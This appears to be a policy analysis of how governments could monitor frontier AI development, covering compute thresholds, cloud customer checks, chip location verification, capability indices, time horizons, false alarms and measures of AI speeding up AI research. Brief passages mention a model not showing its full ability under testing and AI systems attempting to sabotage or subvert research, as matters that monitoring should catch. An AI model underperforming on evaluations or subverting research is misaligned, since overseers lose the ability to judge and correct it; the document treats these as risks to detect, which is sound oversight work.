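The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But with sixfold yearly gains, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

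Lowering the threshold further would bring in many more developers. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $14 million. A run of 10²³ costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory might be able to afford. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ and kept pace with sixfold annual gains would fall to 10²³ in under three years. It would then cover many academic projects that are far from the frontier because their laboratories lack the best techniques.

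Regulators could instead set thresholds by company. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would account for less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and running experiments, and a threshold for a single run does not count those experiments.

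Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the total compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. It is hard to decide which work counts, since a company could relabel capability research as safety research or product development. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its own figures. Total compute use is harder to disguise than the purpose of each experiment, so a company threshold should begin with the total.

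A $500 million revenue threshold for companies would miss a small developer that earns far less but publishes a highly capable open-weight model. A monitor therefore also needs a compute threshold for models.

Compute works best as a first filter. Developers above a low threshold would only have to file a short notice, and evaluation results would then determine whether they had further duties. The European law partly works this way, because a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. A low threshold would create some paperwork for developers of harmless models, but missing a dangerous model could use up all the lead time. Some dangerous models will fall below any practical threshold, so there must also be another way to identify them, such as reports from evaluators or employees.

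### Checking cloud customers

A developer that rents its chips may never appear in sales or customs records, but its cloud company will know about the run. Banks already have to establish who their customers are, and several proposals would extend such "know your customer" rules to cloud computing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The procedures would have included recording the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose. A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models.

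Whether these checks intrude on ordinary people depends on how much computing triggers them. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A hospital that rents eight chips for a month uses fewer than 6,000. If the threshold were a million chip-hours, the hospital and almost every other customer could stay anonymous to the monitor. The federal proposal, by contrast, covered foreign customers regardless of how much they rented, so a cloud company would have needed some information from every customer to find out who was foreign.

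A high reporting threshold makes evasion easier, because a developer can split its work among several cloud companies and keep each share below the threshold. To detect this, the companies would have to pool their records. The pooled records would show who is training large models and when, which would be useful to competitors and foreign spies. A monitor could reduce this risk by collecting only each customer's identity and total chip-hours, and deleting the records after a fixed period.

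Looking at what customers run is more intrusive than counting the computing hours they use. A cloud company may be able to recognise training from steady power use and heavy traffic between chips, without opening any files. But reinforcement learning can resemble ordinary use because the model generates large amounts of text during training. Cryptographic checks might settle doubtful cases without exposing the customer's code. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches also restrict what officials can demand.

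### Tracking where chips are

Location rules are meant mainly to catch smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed that advanced chips sold abroad include a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, which the chip answers using a secret key stored in it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the key or tamper with the hardware.

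Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a way in. The objection is strong against remote shutdown but weaker against location checks, which only require the chip to answer a challenge. Nvidia has since built optional location software for its data centre customers. Buyers may still distrust any such feature. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for chip tracking. If foreign buyers switch to other suppliers, the monitor can no longer track their chips.

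The privacy risk depends on which chips the rule covers. A data centre's location reveals little about any individual, but a gaming card's location is usually somebody's home. A rule that covered only data centre chips, and confirmed only their country or region, would catch most large-scale smuggling without tracking people. Wasil and colleagues point out that chips already in circulation lack the necessary hardware, so governments would have to retrofit them or wait for them to wear out. Even a perfect location check would not show how a chip is used, because a chip can train a forbidden model at its declared address.

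## Measuring capability and recognising a jump

Chip counts and power readings can show that someone is training a large model, but not what it will be able to do. Measuring that requires evaluations, and any single benchmark is useful only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that a test of 1,000 equally hard questions finely separates models near that level but cannot separate models well above or below it. If the questions range from easy to hard, the test covers more models, but only a few questions help measure each one, so the scores are noisy.

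### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets round this by joining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows from three numbers:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores rise with ability. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50 percent.

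Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5. If the difficulty is only 0.5, it predicts 99 percent for GPT-4 and almost 100 for GPT-5, which is too close to tell the two models apart.

Nobody observes C, D or a directly, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 real scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have no tests in common if the scores of enough other models link their tests. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. Item response theory uses right and wrong answers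 to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no more detailed results available.

The scale's units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150 on the public version of the scale. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

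Reducing ability to one number loses information. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about recognising places in pictures. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the number into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. A general index can also understate a jump in one dangerous skill, so anyone monitoring for hacking ability should keep a separate index for it. Epoch AI built one from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

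### Time horizons

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take a skilled person, which means more to an official than an index value of 150. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

To measure it, METR has models attempt tasks for which it has measured or estimated how long people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

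P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent success but only 1 hour at 80 percent. Putting both values into the formula gives 90 percent success on tasks of about 13 minutes. So a model with a 14-hour horizon is still far from reliably doing a day and a half of someone's work.

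Other estimates for Opus 4.6 are nearer 12 hours, but the uncertainty is much larger than that difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a 12-hour estimate could mean anything from 6 to 24 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers eight months of progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was obviously better.

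Over several years the trend is still clear. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The estimates are less reliable for the most capable models. In March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and it warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR's update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), added longer tasks but still had relatively few that the newest models failed. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the point where its curve crosses 50 percent lies beyond the data, and the estimate of that point depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

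Estimates for Mythos Preview show how serious this problem can be. Todd inferred a horizon of about 40 hours from the model's scores on other benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter article about the model, used a similar method and got 87 hours. Anthropic reported that in June 2026 METR ran Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, but relied partly on information from the developer.

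Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them would be expensive. Paying three experts $100 an hour each to attempt 100 tasks of 40 hours would cost METR $1.2 million. If the longest horizon among models grew tenfold a year, it would rise from 12 hours to 40 in a little over six months.

### Mythos Preview: a jump or an acceleration?

Anthropic tracks its own models with a private version of the Epoch index. This version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Until early 2026, the scores of the company's best models rose along a nearly straight line, but Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

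To measure the change, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. Even with the same scores, this ratio depends heavily on where the second line starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year when the break is at Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.86. When the break is at the next model, Opus 4.6, the slopes are 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

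The article's author read scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. The gain was 8 points in the two months between their announcements, when the old trend predicted 2.6. The new score exactly fits a one-off jump of 5.4 points followed by a return to the old slope, a lasting rise in the slope to 48 points a year with no jump, or any mixture of a smaller jump and a smaller rise. One new score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, however accurately Anthropic measures it.

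A slope measured across a single gap also partly reflects the company's release schedule. Todd suggests allowing three months instead of two, since Mythos Preview was not generally available when Anthropic announced it. That would lower the slope from 48 to 32 points a year. But Anthropic staff had an early version on 24 February, only 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out, and counting to that day would raise the slope to more than 150 points a year.

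Opus 4.7 was an early hint that progress had not permanently sped up. It came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was back on the old trend. This is weak evidence because Mythos Preview belonged to a larger and more expensive class of model, and it probably arrived too late to help much with building Opus 4.7.

Later models are more useful for telling a jump from an acceleration, because the two would lead to different scores for them. The table projects forward from 158.9, Anthropic's June figure for Mythos Preview, at the old slope and at the two faster ones.

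| Model and month | Measured score (95% interval) | Predicted at 15.7 a year | Predicted at 28.8 a year | Predicted at 67.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 161.5 | 163.7 | 170.1 |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 162.8 | 166.1 | 175.8 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | 165.5 | 170.9 | 187.0 |

The June score made the steepest slope very unlikely. The milder acceleration stayed inside the interval in June and July and fell outside it only in September, five months after the jump. Even this slightly overstates how quickly the scores could rule it out, because the table treats the starting score as exact and Anthropic recalculates the whole index at each release.

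Anthropic interpreted Mythos 5 as continuing the old trend, "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump. In July it reported that Opus 5 was the first model in its class to score above the old trend line, but called the evidence inconclusive. Its August risk report mentioned early signs of a possible further acceleration, though by September Anthropic still saw none in the index. The index could miss such a change because most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so a small number of hard ones determine the scores at the top.

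Todd reports an outside estimate that Mythos Preview was about on trend for the whole field once Anthropic's scores were converted to Epoch's public scale. Anthropic had been behind other developers on that scale and may just have caught up. Todd also considers an unusually large training run plausible, which would bring gains forward without speeding up later progress. Monitoring only Anthropic would have exaggerated the change for society, but the industry average alone could have hidden a company pulling ahead in coding.

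### Breakpoints and false alarms

A break in a trend chosen after looking at the data is a poor basis for an alarm, because people naturally put it just before the most surprising point, where the change in slope looks largest.

The 95 percent interval for Mythos Preview extends about 3.3 points either side of its score, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 1.7. If Opus 4.6 has the same standard error and the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Over two months, an error of that size is equivalent to about 14 points a year, nearly the whole of the old slope. So even if the underlying trend had not changed, measurement error would at least nearly double the measured slope between two such models about one time in six.

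The extra 5.4 points are about 2.25 standard errors. If Anthropic had named this release in advance as the one to test, an excess that large would occur by chance about once in 80 times. But a jump at any of the eight releases could have prompted the same excitement, and the probability of at least one excess this large by chance is about 1 in 11. The jump was probably real, especially given the hacking results, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks on the chart.

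Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly a jump in progress could be detected. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and had a program search for the best place to break the trend line. The program raised an alarm if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, and when the acceleration applied to every model, it detected the doubling within 2 to 3 months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

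They then ran the program on artificial data with no acceleration. It still raised an alarm in 38 percent of cases on average, and in 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Because the program could choose the break, it could usually find a stretch where chance had made progress look faster.

The value of such an alarm depends on how common real accelerations are (the base rate). Suppose one occurs in 10 of every 100 periods, and the program catches all of them. It also raises false alarms in 38 percent of the other 90, or about 34. Only 10 of the 44 alarms would be real. That would justify a few phone calls to developers, but not an order to stop training.

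On real data, the program placed a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the alarm threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. Time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time, with their doubling period falling from 7 months to 4. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the index and the time horizon are strongly correlated and both depend heavily on similar kinds of tests.

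Two precautions reduce false alarms. One is to refit the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break at the time. Anthropic did this with its own index. The other is to set the rule for declaring an acceleration in advance. For example, a monitor could start an inquiry when a model is 5 points above the existing trend, and declare an acceleration only if the next two top models move further away from it.

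Waiting for those models takes months, and an open-weight model with similar hacking ability arrived only six to seven months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. But many decisions can be made without the answer. A model that can break into hospital computers calls for restricted access and urgent repairs whether or not its successor arrives early. The distinction matters mainly for setting the pace of future testing and deciding whether to slow development.

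### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If dangerous abilities appear without any warning in weaker models, trends will be little help in predicting them. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do appear this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

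Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is p⁵:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
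| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

A model's underlying skill can improve steadily while its score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's progress looked smooth. They also found that over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for choosing the correct multiple-choice option. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition programs by using a strict enough scoring rule.

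This explains many of the graphs, but it doesn't make the danger gradual, because an exploit that almost works doesn't get an attacker into anyone's computer. In Anthropic's July results on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, average marks rose much less sharply than the number of complete exploits. The test awards up to 16 marks for progress towards a complete attack. When testers encouraged the models to keep trying, Sonnet 5 averaged 4.2 marks, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6, Opus 5 averaged 10.1 and Mythos 5 averaged 10.8. Over two sets of trials, the models produced 0, 2, 99 and 132 complete exploits respectively.

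Counting only complete exploits would have given almost no warning from Opus 4.8, but its partial marks showed that it was already about a third of the way to complete exploits. A monitor should therefore record partial progress for early warning and complete success for judging the immediate danger. Partial marks also nearly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so not every sudden rise comes from scoring that ignores partial progress.

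Later work suggests that some abilities do have a real threshold. In a 2024 paper on emergence, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, even with smoother scoring, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value.

Forecasts have had mixed success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Ho and colleagues cite Owen's 2024 finding that training compute predicts benchmark scores moderately well, and later work by Schaeffer and others showing that how well it predicts them depends on the scoring rule. In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that models still lacked by giving small models extra training on the task. This made the ability appear earlier, and in some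 cases they could predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have it.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would match a fourfold increase in compute after about nine months, which would be an excellent lead time for a monitor. However, testers must already know which ability to train for, so the method would not have predicted a skill nobody had thought to look for.

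### How often to test

Even a good test reveals that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only when someone runs it and the result is correct. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024). In their simulations, testing fails when it underestimates how dangerous AI systems are or detects a crossing late. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between developers.

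A simplified calculation shows where the lag comes from. Suppose testers run an evaluation every T weeks, and each one detects a capability that is present with probability p. A crossing happens on average halfway between two tests, so the first chance to notice comes T/2 weeks later. Each miss adds another T weeks, and the average number of misses is (1 − p)/p. The expected delay is therefore:

delay = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(1/p − 1/2)

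If testers run a test every 26 weeks and it detects a new capability half the time, the average delay between the capability appearing and being detected is 39 weeks. Improving the test until it works 90 percent of the time cuts the delay to 16 weeks. Running the original test every 4 weeks instead cuts it to 6.

Frequent testing looks better here, but the formula holds only if tests fail independently of one another. In practice, a test may miss a capability because its tasks are too easy or its testers have not given the model the right tools, and repeating the same test will not help. A monitor needs frequent cheap tests and an occasional thorough test by people who use different methods.

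More tests also mean more false alarms. If a test wrongly reports a danger 5 percent of the time, running it every 4 weeks gives an almost even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testers could reduce that chance to about 3 percent by requiring a positive result from a second, independent test before raising an alarm. But if both tests were only as sensitive as the weak test, they would both detect a real danger only a quarter of the time, and the average delay would rise from 6 weeks to 14. A more sensitive second test would be better, even if it is too expensive to run routinely.

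To allow for the testing delay, a developer can set the alarm threshold below the level it considers dangerous. In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, or about 20 weeks. At that rate, an alarm set at half the dangerous level would give 20 weeks' warning if testing were instantaneous. The 6-week delay would reduce this to 14 weeks, while the 39-week delay would mean the alarm came about 19 weeks after AI reached the dangerous level.

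This margin protects against steady growth much better than against a jump. Mythos Preview's 5.4 extra points on Anthropic's index equalled about four months of ordinary progress. If hacking ability had risen by the same amount, one model would have used up nearly the whole margin. The remedy is to test partly trained versions, so that a large jump between released models becomes several smaller steps inside the company. Competition discourages such testing because every pause for it delays a release.

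### Ranking the measures

The ranks below are judgements based on the evidence above. A rank of 1 means the cheapest, the earliest warning or the hardest to game, depending on the column.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index, such as Epoch's | 1: reuses existing scores, and the calculation takes seconds | 4: usually starts at release and needs later models to confirm a trend | 1: many benchmarks would have to move together |
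| Forecasts from smaller or partly trained models | 2: the developer often trains these models anyway | 1: possible before the final model exists | 4: only the developer has the data |
| Repeated tests for one dangerous capability | 3: needs specialists and realistic tasks | 2: weeks or months before release, if testers have access | 3: testers or the model may not show its full ability |
| Time horizon | 4: needs people to complete ever longer tasks | 3: possible before release, but new tasks take time to build | 2: private tasks help, but there are few long ones |

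Researchers studying benchmark gaming have mostly looked for scores that are too high. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers advertise with ones they don't, and found abilities only 0.12 units higher on the advertised set, a difference equivalent to less than three months of progress and not statistically significant. But if a high score triggers legal duties, a developer has an incentive to make a dangerous model look weak, which that comparison would not reveal. The developer could give the model too little time, leave out useful tools or remove the benchmarks on which it does best.

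A developer's forecast of a model's capability is the earliest warning of a jump, but also the easiest to manipulate. A monitor should therefore ask for forecasts before training and compare them later with an index that outsiders can calculate. A developer that forecasts ordinary progress and then releases a model several months ahead of trend may have made an honest mistake. If it happens again, evaluators have good reason to ask for access to the next model while it is still training.

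## Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research

A forecast for one model doesn't measure the pace of the research behind it. If AI systems are speeding up that research, later models will tend to arrive sooner than people would expect from past experience, including models that are dangerous in ways nobody tests for yet. Monitors who noticed the speedup early would know to expect faster gains before any particular capability appeared.

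AI companies hold almost all the evidence of how much AI speeds up their research. A new model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation, as Brinsa (2026) observes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The useful records are computing budgets, logs of AI agents and accounts of how researchers spend their time. These need not include customer data, but they contain a good deal of information about employees and trade secrets.

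### Fourteen possible measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and development (R&D) and its effects. It rates how feasible each measure is to collect and how sensitive the results would be. The table groups the measures by their main use, though several have more than one.

| Main question | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
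|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| | AI alone compared with people, and with people using AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Is AI doing it? | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
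| | How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| | Compute as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Is progress faster? | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Can people still oversee it? | Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
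| | Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-made work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Companies already have the data for some of these measures. An accountant can calculate compute's share of R&D spending from the company's books. A rising share may mean that machines are replacing human labour, but it may also mean that chips became more expensive or that the company started a large training run. Data on how the company divides its compute helps distinguish these explanations, because automation should increase the amount used by AI agents working for its own staff relative to the amount used to serve customers.

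Counting defects takes the most effort. The company has to label which parts of a program AI wrote, record how carefully someone reviewed them, and wait for mistakes to surface. For a scientific analysis, reviewers may not agree on what counts as a mistake. Comparing AI with people is expensive because the testers must hire skilled researchers to do the same tasks.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry totals, for four of the measures: the division of compute, compute's share of spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and attempts at subversion. Totals would give companies limited confidentiality because there are so few frontier developers. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

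The measure of researchers' time comes closest to mass surveillance. In the proposed version, software would classify what is on each researcher's screen, and the company would report only averages. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem. They also note that AI agents can be monitored continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. Monitoring could therefore start with the agents' logs and exclude researchers' screens. This would provide less information about how people's work is changing, but screen monitoring would also be incomplete because it misses the thinking researchers do away from their computers.

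Many of the fourteen measures are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. They may also change very little when progress changes a lot. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most 10 times as fast. Raising AI's share from 90 to 99 percent raises that limit to 100 times. Headcount is also ambiguous. A company may hire more researchers as automation advances, because the few things only people can do become more valuable.

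### Why staff surveys mislead

Surveys are easy to run, and in February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer hard enough to settle the question. The company asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

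METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes problems with this survey. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so 16 people who thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 1 percent. The survey's heading stated that it would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people still gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with people whose answers were reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question, but METR found that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

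METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It also objected to the reasoning, because ruling out full automation does not rule out AI dramatically speeding up research while people still choose its direction.

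Anthropic asked more people the next time, in a March 2026 opt-in Slack poll of about 130 people. The median answer was that AI had multiplied output by four. Opt-in polls tend to attract people with strong views on the subject, and this question would have been hard to answer accurately even with a perfect sample. Someone who builds an interactive chart in an hour with AI may truthfully say that it would have taken a week by hand, but they might never have built it without AI.

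METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of the work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

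METR's sample was not representative either, as only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have remembered METR's trial from early 2025, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers in that trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people judge their own speed badly.

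METR advises companies to ask about value, survey more people, and put the question to managers or productivity specialists, who have to decide whether AI is worth its price. Repeating the survey with the same people would let a monitor compare their predictions with their later reports.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

Much better evidence came from outsiders who could see the company's data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026.

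METR's team interviewed about 15 employees. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, compute and staffing figures, records of AI use, and forecasts for a future model. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

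Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, the index's yearly gain rose from 15 points before October 2025 to 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these fitted the data about equally well.

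The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this might be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

On a graph of Anthropic's public models, progress appeared to jump once at Mythos Preview and then return to its old slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation no longer fits once the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same.) There may still have been a jump. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. Either way, someone monitoring only released models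 could have seen the jump and missed the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On the index, that would be about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. The guess is very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

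AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gain on open-ended work could be quite different.

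### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. One way to estimate their gain starts from the code they write. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, converts this into research output with a standard formula from economics:

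U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has grown, β is the share of time researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the factor by which their total output has grown. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.8. This estimate assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes it too low. It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which probably makes it too high, because AI often uses more lines to do the same job. Correcting for the extra lines with a rough figure from METR's early trial lowers the estimate to about 2.

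Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more progress algorithms must supply to explain the doubling. Cotra is also at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in capabilities comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of that progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must now supply three times as much for total progress to double. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must now supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

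Finding better algorithms in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

S = √(L × C)

S is the multiple by which algorithmic progress speeds up, L is the multiple by which labour increases, and C is the multiple by which compute for experiments increases beyond its usual growth. If C is 1, meaning no extra compute, L = S², so a twofold speed-up needs 4 times the labour and a threefold speed-up needs 9 times.

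These results depend heavily on the weight given to labour relative to compute. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. The table also includes a labour weight of 0.3 to show what happens if research depends mostly on compute.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
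|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
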